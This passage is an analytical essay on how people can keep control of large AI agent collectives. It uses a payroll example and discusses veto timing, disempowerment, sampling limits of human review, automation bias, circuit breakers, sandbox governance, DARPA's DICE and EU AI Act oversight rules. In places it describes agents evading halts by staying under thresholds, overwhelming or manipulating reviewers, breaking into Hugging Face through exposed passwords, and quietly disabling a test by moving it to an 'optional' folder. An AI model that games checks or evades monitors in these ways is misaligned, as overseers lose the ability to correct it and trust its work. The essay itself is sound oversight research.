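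A veto is useful only if people can use it in time. In the example, if the engineers intervene in time in only half the cases, the veto is worth $250,000, which is less than it costs. If banks can recall a wrong payment until midnight, engineers who stop the agents at 9 p.m. can reverse the whole day's errors, but by 1 a.m. they can only prevent new ones. When harm is complete within seconds, people have to restrain the agents beforehand, by setting a limit or requiring approval.

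Delay can also reduce the value of the action under review. If an hour's wait halved the benefit of the good overtime change from 10 to 5, waiting for a perfect engineer to review it would be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as releasing the change unchecked. Not acting can have irreversible effects too, since a worker who misses a rent payment because the review wasn't finished may lose her home.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe a false alarm from 1980. Computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared the different warning systems and found that the report was wrong. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so it was very important that people could hold off while they checked. The officers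 could wait, at least briefly, because American submarines could retaliate even after a first strike. Without the submarines, the pressure to launch on a warning would have been much greater. A company's ability to stop its AI agents and wait depends on similar preparations, such as a backup system for paying wages.

This argument doesn't always favour the people who currently hold power. A government could use perfectly obedient agents to make itself impossible to remove, which would close off its citizens' choices just as a runaway collective would.

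### The right to decide

Both arguments weaken as agents improve, and neither would give people much reason to keep control if agents made fewer mistakes than any engineer and could repair the ones they made. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) offers a reason that doesn't depend on how well agents perform. He objects to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal in which a superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they were smarter and readier to agree, and would act on the answer. Cortese argues that building such an AI would be wrong even if it were completely safe, because it would decide humanity's fate on humanity's behalf. He sees the wish to determine the conditions of one's own life as central to being human, and as reflected in the importance people have attached to liberty, rights and democracy.

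Suppose the payroll agents start paying everyone weekly and put a tenth of each wage into savings, and they are right that this makes workers better off. A worker could accept all of that and still object that nobody asked her. Bales, in 2024 work summarised by Chin and colleagues, uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. This can happen without domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, and without people losing the ability to get what they want.

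The most serious objection is that people may do great harm by insisting on deciding for themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, describes people as selfish, close-minded and incompetent. It argues that well-aligned AI could be much better in every respect, and that refusing to hand over control could therefore be "a grave mistake". If agents could run a country's ambulances so well that they saved 500 more lives a year, anyone who insisted on human dispatchers would have to justify the additional deaths. Even if adults are entitled to make bad decisions about their own lives, that right doesn't obviously extend to services other people depend on.

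A defender of self-determination can accept AI ambulance dispatchers. Voters who choose them, and can replace them after the next election, have exercised their right to decide. The objection therefore refutes the claim that people must make every decision themselves, but it doesn't show that they should give up the authority to choose who does. It would show that only if a handover had to be permanent to work, perhaps because people would predictably take back control at the worst moment. That could happen, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of it in advance, and a permanent handover would bind later generations who never agreed to it.

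Another difficulty is whose self-determination counts. An argument from self-determination supports giving power to the people whose lives a decision affects, and a company's owners are often not those people. The twelve engineers may control the agents completely while the workers have no say over their own wages.

Cortese also applies his principle to machines. He thinks it unethical to confine an intelligent, self-modifying agent to values someone else chose, so he rejects permanent human control as well as permanent AI control. He proposes that an AI raise human intelligence to match its own before each new step in its self-improvement, so that neither could decide for the other. His objection to permanent human control applies only if AI agents have a will or interests of their own, and Pitt and colleagues deny that present AI has either. If future agents did, the principle that now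 supports human control would also limit it.

### Institutions that need people

The last argument comes from *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, which describes a risk it calls gradual disempowerment. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. People who are needed can bargain, strike, emigrate or refuse orders. As AI takes over their work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it or seizing power.

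Kulveit et al. trace the loss of human influence in three areas. In the economy, people lose their wages and their part in decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and harmful ideas could spread more easily once the groups that hold them no longer depend on human labour. In politics, a state administered by AI could run efficiently with little need for its citizens' participation. Each change can reinforce the others, since economic power shapes both politics and culture. Kulveit et al. argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and would amount to an existential catastrophe.

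Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes it less answerable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a state becomes less dependent on its people, at least while it still needs them for most other things.

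*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, suggests how small effects might contribute to the larger process. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well. Important economic and cultural work would then move away from those values, even though every team included a person. The paper also notes that the scenario in Kulveit et al. is more permanent and pervasive than anything it examines in individual conversations, and that deferring to an AI system isn't a problem in itself.

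The most common reason for doubt is ownership. Interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested to a guest who defended the theory that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people and their incomes need not fall. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who earn no wages could still live on capital, which AI could invest for them, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People would also still decide what culture to pay for. On this view, the more likely danger is extreme concentration of power among the few people who own capital or run governments and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and their small number would let them coordinate to prevent it. The notes, based on one person's couple of days of work, give a rough estimate that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times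 less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Ownership protects people only while something enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting those investments. Formal authority can also outlast real power, as with the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes. But Parliament's supporters beheaded one of his predecessors and drove out another, so the example fits a violent struggle for power at least as well as a gradual loss of it.

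Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of struggle. They include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them, and they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, and they may do so merely because they expect powerful AI. He borrows an image from a history of warfare, in which technology "opens the door" but people decide whether to go through it.

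This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but the worry remains. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people resist while institutions still depend on them, they may well succeed, but the same protest twenty years later might do the institutions no harm. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which could make a late response even harder.

The payroll collective shows that self-control and dependence on people are separate matters. Even at stage five, when no outsider can override it, the collective depends on fees from customers, who can leave if they don't get what they want. That gives it a reason to keep paying wages correctly. It would lose that reason if most of its customers were companies that agents ran for other agents. Conversely, a collective that always obeys its owner may leave everyone else with no leverage.

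### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents outside human control should be prohibited. Their paper divides agents into five levels. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into seventeen months after the paper appeared.

| Level | What the AI model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | People |
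| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | People decide how functions work, the system decides when |
| Tool call | Chooses which tool to use and with what inputs | People decide what is done, the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | People decide which functions exist, the system decides the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | The system |

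They then used product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research to assess how greater agent autonomy affects each of fourteen values. They found that it brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as helpfulness and efficiency, and increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code an agent can use, and they can, for example, block its communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a breach nobody foresaw. The researchers conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend semi-autonomous agents with reliable overrides and better ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

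Their paper also considers replies from supporters of full autonomy, who say that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or offset human error and irrationality. Others argue that artificial general intelligence would by nature be fully autonomous, so a ban would rule out a technology that might help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds general intelligence, people should still keep some level of control over it. They are assuming that general intelligence can exist without full autonomy, which is what the second group disputes.

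The definition of full autonomy is also a problem. The payroll agents write and run code at stage one, when an engineer approves every change and people hold all seven powers. The last row of the table, read literally, would count them as fully autonomous. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a better test because it depends on who sets the limits. But it applies to one agent at a time. If one payroll agent only wrote code and another only ran it, neither would be fully autonomous, although the pair might be. A prohibition for collectives would have to cover what the members can do together.

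Their survey lists foreseeable harms but doesn't measure how often they occur, and the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit could become outdated. The case for a prohibition is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, and weaker for an agent in a sealed test environment whose worst failure would waste a few hours of computing time.

### How much control each argument justifies

The four arguments support control at different levels.

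| Argument | Approval of each action | Power to stop | Authority over goals and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Only for doubtful actions, with an accurate reviewer and a cheap delay | Yes, if someone can notice the error in time | Yes, for faults in the goals themselves or in how the agents interact |
| Irreversible harm | Yes, for actions that nobody could undo | Yes, for harm that builds up slowly | Yes, at least over the rules that let people take powers back |
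| Self-determination | No, unless the people affected want it | Yes, to make their decisions effective | Yes, and the people affected should hold it |
| Dependence on people | No | Yes, but not enough by itself | Yes, backed by property, votes or work that institutions need |

None of these arguments justifies having engineers approve all 10,000 of the payroll agents' daily actions. Stage three, at which the engineers see only exceptions, could satisfy the first two arguments if permanent changes, such as deleting records, still needed approval. Self-determination would also require the workers to have some say in the rules for their pay, and the engineers could deny them that say at any stage.

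At stage four, the agents write the rules and the engineers keep a veto. That may be enough to correct errors if the engineers understand the rules and the veto works. It falls short of self-determination, because the agents decide which rules people get to consider. Stage five removes people's power to stop the collective and their authority over its goals, so the first three arguments all count against it. The third would do so even if the agents never made a mistake. Whether the fourth does too depends largely on whether the collective's customers are still people who can take their business elsewhere.

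## Can people control a collective too large and fast to follow?

So far the payroll agents have taken 10,000 actions a day. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 agents takes 60 actions an hour around the clock, or 1.44 million a day in total. An engineer who spends two minutes on each action can check 240 in eight hours, or one in 6,000. If she picks them at random and 100 of the day's actions contain a certain fault, she has about a 1.7% chance of seeing any of those 100.

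If all twelve engineers did nothing but review, the chance would rise to about 18%. The company would need about 177 reviewers for a 95% chance, and 6,000 to check every action. Random checks work much better for common faults. If 1% of all actions were faulty, a single reviewer would have a 91% chance of seeing one. Sampling can therefore show how well the collective works in general, but it will probably miss a rare fault, which can still be disastrous.

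Supervising software could help by ranking actions by risk. If all 100 faulty actions were among the riskiest 1% and the engineer sampled only from those, her chance of seeing one would be 81%. But she would never see an action that the software wrongly ranked as safe, and AI supervisors often miss the same faults as the agents they watch. She should probably spend part of her day checking a random sample of all actions, even though most of them will be routine.

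### What reviewers miss

A reviewer can also miss the fault in an action they check. If the engineer notices only half of the faults in the actions she reviews, her 1.7% chance falls to about 0.8%.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Yet earlier research had found that even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator's skills also fade without practice, although she needs them most in an emergency. If a computer decides faster than she can and takes more into account, she can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results are acceptable.

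*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) describes the same two problems in AI. People overseeing a fraud detector that reads thousands of records a second have too much to follow, while people who rarely have to make a judgment get distracted or lose interest. The payroll engineers could have both problems at once, because they have 1.44 million actions to watch and hardly any need a decision.

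Experiments have since measured "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

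In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. People tended to improve the result when they were better at the task than the AI system, and to make it worse when the AI system was better. This fits the off-switch game, in which an unreliable reviewer can be worse than none. However, the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether people would stop a rare catastrophe, and none about who should have the final say.

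In 2022, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and found that most people cannot do what such policies ask of them. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it. Green proposed shifting the burden of proof from the overseer to the agency. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that people can actually perform the planned oversight, and the public should then be able to review the decision.

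### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ross Ashby showed in the 1950s why a controller with few options struggles to control a system that can go wrong in many ways. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states something can have. Suppose 64 disturbances can affect the payroll, and the engineers have four responses: withdraw the latest release, hold payments, block access to a file or go back to last month's rules.

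Ashby assumed that one response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. The engineers assign one of their four responses to each of the 64 disturbances, so at least one response has to deal with 16 or more of them. By the assumption, those 16 disturbances lead to 16 different outcomes. In general, if *D* is the number of disturbances and *R* the number of responses, then

number of outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

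Even if the engineers choose the best response every time, at least 64 / 4 = 16 outcomes remain possible. They would need 64 responses to guarantee a single outcome, such as every wage arriving correctly, and at least eight to limit the outcomes to eight.

The assumption often fails in practice. The clearest case is a total shutdown, which has the same outcome for all 64 disturbances because nobody gets paid. Ashby's law therefore implies that twelve engineers can't steer 1,000 agents precisely with a few crude commands, but it doesn't rule out stopping them.

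Chin and colleagues point out that variety also depends on how often a controller can intervene. An engineer who chooses one of the four responses once a day has four possible courses of action. If she chooses once an hour for eight hours, she has 4⁸, or 65,536. A fast collective reduces this advantage because it may act 60,000 times between her choices.

The company can therefore increase its responses with supervising software or reduce the disturbances with restrictions. Engineers can prepare hundreds of responses in advance and let the software choose among them within a second. If the restrictions prevent three-quarters of the disturbances, 16 remain, and four responses may be enough to keep the number of outcomes down to four.

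Both sides of the calculation change as a collective learns. If any two of the 64 disturbances can happen together, there are also 2,016 pairs to account for. Engineers can avoid much of this growth by keeping parts of the collective separate, so that a fault in one part doesn't combine with a fault in another.

### Governing the place where agents meet

People could control the conditions in which all the agents in a collective work. A city controls traffic this way when it licenses drivers, sets speed limits and closes roads, without approving every car journey.

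Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that people should invest as seriously in the rules and incentives that agents share as in the behaviour of each model. They illustrate this with a story about a hundred fishing boats. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back with empty holds. The other ten keep fishing and bring home a catch, so fewer captains will turn back next time. Training captains to care about whales won't solve the problem as long as those who ignore the warning earn more.

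Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the same pressure in economic terms. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose work to a careless one. Their proposals for governing such an environment are based on what they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes instead that a single company will build it as a single model, which the company can test before release.

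The paper illustrates this with a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator combines their results. None of them could have written the report alone. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one very capable model, so companies have a reason to build many of them, and common standards for communication let the agents find and hire each other. As more agents connect, the network might become able to do most of the tasks that people can do.

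This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator. It might go unnoticed, because there would be no single model to test. Some members could be human. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building.

Nobody has shown that such a patchwork exists. The hypothesis depends on specialists remaining cheaper than a general model, which may not last, and on agents being easy to connect. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and the risk will come later. But a company has reason to want the safeguards even if it doubts the hypothesis, because 1,000 agents can cause trouble together long before they amount to AGI.

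### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents that trade services inside a sandbox, a closed environment in which every connection to the outside world passes through a gate. They propose four layers of protection for this sandbox.

| Layer | Examples | Powers it could keep with people |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Entry requirements, fees, access limits and automatic halts | Admitting members, supplying resources, changing the rules |
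| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to interrupt the agent | Correcting or stopping individual agents |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live risk tracking, trained human overseers and tools for investigating failures | Judging results |
| Regulation | Liability, safety standards, insurance and limits on concentrated power | Changing the rules, and penalising owners who break them |

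Market design is the least familiar layer. It can include a fee for harm that an agent causes to others. Suppose some of the payroll agents fill a shared database with near-copies of existing notes, making every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. The database could charge a high fee for a note that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verified information. Engineers wouldn't have to read the notes, and agents could still store duplicates, which are sometimes useful. But someone would have to set the fee and judge what counts as redundant.

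The sandbox has what Tomašev and colleagues call a leakage problem. A payroll collective is valuable only because it moves real money, and any channel that lets money out can also let mistakes out. Isolating the collective completely would be safe, but it would prevent it from paying anyone. They suggest that a person approve consequential outputs before they leave the sandbox, but they acknowledge that a capable collective could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

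Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently missed one in ten harmful events, all four together would miss one in 10,000, but if they always missed the same events, they would still miss one in ten. Several layers might well fail together here, because market rules, monitors and investigators could all depend on the same activity log.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a collective could be easier to govern than a single powerful model, since people can observe messages between agents more easily than the inside of a model. This holds for plain-language messages sent through a known channel, but less so when agents change what words mean or coordinate by moving a file. They propose a framework without testing any of it, and acknowledge that many of the measures still need development.

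In a related proposal, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would divide these jobs among three separate branches, much as constitutions separate legislature, executive and courts. At the payroll company, this would stop an agent from approving its own tax change. But people would keep power only if they controlled at least one branch, because a collective whose agents ran all three would be better organised but still self-controlled. The design comes from a foundation that plans to run it with its own digital token. Ruan illustrates it with a hypothetical case of cross-border payments, so the paper offers no evidence yet that the separation works.

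### Limits on members, money and access

A cap on membership is the simplest limit on a whole group. If every payroll agent could start one copy an hour, and the copies could do the same, 1,000 agents would become more than a million in ten hours. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an identity that others can't forge, registered in a central directory and tied to a legal owner, so that some person or company is always responsible for it. Whoever runs the directory could then decide which agents to admit.

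Budgets help people keep control of resources. Qi and colleagues list limits on computing, time, money and energy as basic parts of an agent's design, along with permissions for only what its task needs. But limits on individual agents can add up to a large sum. If each of the 1,000 agents may correct up to $500 of wages a day without approval, together they may move $500,000 a day. A second limit of $20,000 for the whole group would catch a fault that stays within every individual limit.

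Agents that act early can use up a shared limit, leaving nothing for an underpaid worker whose pay correction comes up at four in the afternoon. The engineers could reserve part of the limit for urgent cases, but then they would have to define "urgent" in a way that agents can't stretch.

Limits on access can also divide the collective. Tomašev and colleagues suggest firewalls that would, for example, stop agents that run code from directly calling agents that read private data. Such requests would have to pass through a slow, monitored gateway. If the company split its 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100, only 49,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of agents would be in the same group. The other 450,000 would have to use the gateway, where engineers could log, delay or block their messages. In Ashby's terms, this reduces the disturbances that can combine. It also slows work, since a task that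 needs five groups has to wait at the gateway several times.

Restricted passwords and permissions are the best-tested of these measures, because companies have used them for decades against careless employees and thieves. They fail when the real collective differs from the one the company has documented. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained members through a message board that no membership rule covered, and gained resources by finding exposed passwords. So a company also has to look for groups and channels that it never set up.

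### Automatic halts

The payroll agents take 1.44 million actions a day, or 1,000 a minute. If an engineer needs fifteen minutes to understand an alarm and respond, the agents take 15,000 actions in that time. An automatic halt that reacts within a second would limit this to about 17. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "circuit breaker" from stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. Their circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over most of the computing power. The response could start with higher fees or slower access for a few agents and end with a pause of all non-essential activity.

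Automatic circuit breakers sometimes trip by mistake. Suppose one checks the collective once a minute and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. It will stop the payroll once or twice a day. If the engineers make it less sensitive, so that it gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, those stops will happen about every ten weeks, but it will also miss more real faults, especially slow ones.

In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had helped cause the halts by rushing to sell before them. AI agents that learned to recognise an approaching halt might likewise rush to finish their tasks, just when rushing would do the most harm.

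The agents could also learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers a halt. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some of the triggers to be secret and to change over time, as with financial audits. Secrecy makes the halt harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to evaluate. Unless an independent inspector could see the threshold, customers couldn't tell whether the company had set it to protect them or for its own convenience.

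When one control covers the whole group, its failure can affect every agent at once. If every action had to pass a gate that worked 99.9% of the time, the gate would be down for almost nine hours a year. The company would have to decide beforehand whether the agents should stop during those hours or carry on without supervision. Installing several gates, any one of which could check an action, would shorten the outages but give an attacker more places to break in.

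Tomašev and colleagues also worry about capture, in which powerful people, or the collective itself, could take over the directory, the monitors and the halts and use them for their own purposes. A company that concentrates control to make a collective governable also creates what a usurper would most want. It can reduce this risk by giving the directory, the halts and the right to restart to different people. It also needs preparations that make a stop feasible, such as a way to pay wages without the agents.

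### DARPA's plan for controlled emergence

The US defence agency DARPA wants to keep command of AI collectives without using central gates or orchestrators. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), its call for proposals, describes an orchestrator as a bottleneck and a "catastrophic single point of failure". In a war, an enemy could destroy it or cut its communications. DARPA wants abilities to emerge from the interaction of many different agents, while built-in controls keep the group predictable and faithful to its mission.

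Each agent would have an adaptor, software that coordinates with other agents and keeps its own agent in its assigned role over thousands of steps. The coordination would let agents divide up a mission and agree on the facts even if some of them fail or lie.

The call gives an example of how the second job might work. Researchers run a model on the same question and answer with and without an assigned role, and record the numbers inside the model each time. The difference between the two recordings is a "role vector" *v*. If *h* is the model's internal state at a later step, the adaptor replaces it with

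*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets how strongly it pushes the model back towards the role. If *α* is too small, the agent drifts, and if it is too large, the agent may become rigid and fail to find new solutions. The method needs access to the inside of the model. For models that companies keep closed, DARPA suggests incentives, or norms that agents enforce on each other.

The programme has no results yet. Research teams had until August 25, 2026 to submit proposals. In DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026), applicants were still asking what kind of agents the agency had in mind. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *DICE*, the work will take place in simulations and does not include building or deploying autonomous systems in the real world.

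The earlier evidence is also thin. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, slides presenting the programme for DARPA, Jha (2026) reports that existing experiments with decentralised coordination involve fewer than 50 agents and simple missions. Studies of steering a model towards a role have mostly used single requests, not long tasks. DARPA plans to start with 500 agents that exchange 5,000 messages, continue with 5,000 agents and 50,000 messages, and finish with 100,000 agents and a million messages. Each stage allows only about ten messages per agent. The agents on the July 2026 message board exchanged almost 60 messages and files each, so even the largest planned simulation may involve less contact per agent than a group that formed by accident.

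The planned tests will also leave open some questions about control. In the first phase, DARPA will compare decentralised teams with a centrally orchestrated one. Later, decentralised teams will compete only against each other, so the results won't show whether an orchestrator would have done better at that size. The main measures are how far a collective can grow, how fast it adapts and how well it survives failures. A team could score well on all three even if a commander couldn't change its mission halfway through.

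Resilience might work against control, because a collective that keeps going when it loses members and connections could also keep going when its own commander tries to remove them, as with the delivery agents that found a way round a closed region. On paper, people keep the power to set the mission, while agents assign the work and, in the last phase, create other agents. It is less clear who can change the rules, since the call allows both norms that people set beforehand and norms that emerge during a mission. Controlled emergence would be much more convincing as human control if the tests included an order to stop.

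### Meaningful human control

Whether people need to approve individual actions depends on what makes control worth having. One influential answer came from debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu recount that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and that it soon became central to United Nations discussions of these weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions.

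The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The "tracing" condition requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. Both conditions adapt an older theory of moral responsibility, according to which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

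Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a collective with 1.44 million actions a day could in principle meet both. Suppose a flood hits a town the week before payday and the company decides that workers there should get their wages early. The agents are tracking a human reason if they bring the payments forward and would not have done so without the flood. If they refuse because early payments lower their punctuality score, they are not tracking it, even if all their previous payments were correct. The company could test for tracking in a simulation by changing the reasons and checking whether the agents' behaviour changes. To meet the tracing condition, it would need an engineer who understood the rules for early payments well enough to answer for them, and naming whoever was on duty would not be enough.

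The two conditions can conflict. Jonker and colleagues observe that agents must adapt to new circumstances to track human reasons, but if they adapt by themselves, people will probably stop understanding the system. For example, a payroll collective that revised its own rules for every flood, strike and tax reform might respond very well to people's needs but eventually work in a way nobody could explain.

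Jonker and colleagues want people and agents to share the work of adapting. In their four-step loop, the system monitors what happens, analyses it, plans a change and carries it out. At each step, the agent contributes data, the person contributes moral judgment, and either can object. The person makes the final decision about any change, and the reasons are recorded. Their worked example is software that helps someone negotiate fairly. The agent could calculate whether an outcome is equal, proportional to what each side invested or matched to each side's needs, but it can't settle which of these is fair. The example involves one person and one agent, and they report no trial with a large group.

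The idea may still suit a large group, because people would have to understand only changes to the rules, not every action. If the payroll agents proposed 50 rule changes a day and each took half an hour to examine, the reviews would take 25 hours a day. That would occupy a little more than three of the twelve engineers, which is far more realistic than needing 6,000 reviewers. People would also keep the power to change the rules, and might later use it to take back other powers. But this works only if the agents can't change a rule without proposing the change. When one agent moved a test to a folder named "optional" and agents stopped running it as a result, they changed a rule without anything that looked like a proposal.

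Meaningful human control is still more a philosophical idea than a standard. Liu and Xu note that it has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Two inspectors could disagree about which human reasons are relevant, since those of the engineers, owners and workers may all differ. A collective that tracks the owners' reasons perfectly could still treat the workers badly.

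### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

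The law thus protects the power to judge results and stop the system. It does not require human approval of every action, so it allows people to control the system as a whole. It focuses more than meaningful human control does on what an overseer must be able to do, and less on whose reasons the system should follow. A system could meet Article 14 because an engineer can understand and halt it, but fail the tracking condition because it pursues an aim that the affected workers would reject.

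These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Courts and regulators have therefore had no chance to decide what "effectively oversee" means when a system takes 1,000 actions a minute.

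The evidence on human oversight suggests that a capable interface and a warning about automation bias may not be enough. Dratsch's experienced radiologists presumably knew that AI could be wrong, but its mistakes still affected their readings. Regulators could follow Green's suggestion and ask providers for experiments in which real overseers try to find planted faults at normal working speed. The payroll company could run such a test cheaply by hiding 100 harmless faults among a day's actions and counting how many its engineers and their software found.

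Article 14 also applies to a single AI system, but a collective may consist of many. The payroll company, the bank and the timesheet company may each comply if each has an overseer who can understand and halt its own agents, even though nobody oversees what the agents do together. Some collectives may not be covered at all. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that makes decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of employment, but it might not include software that only calculates wages from contracts and hours. The same 1,000 agents could then come under Article 14 if they began to decide who gets a pay rise.
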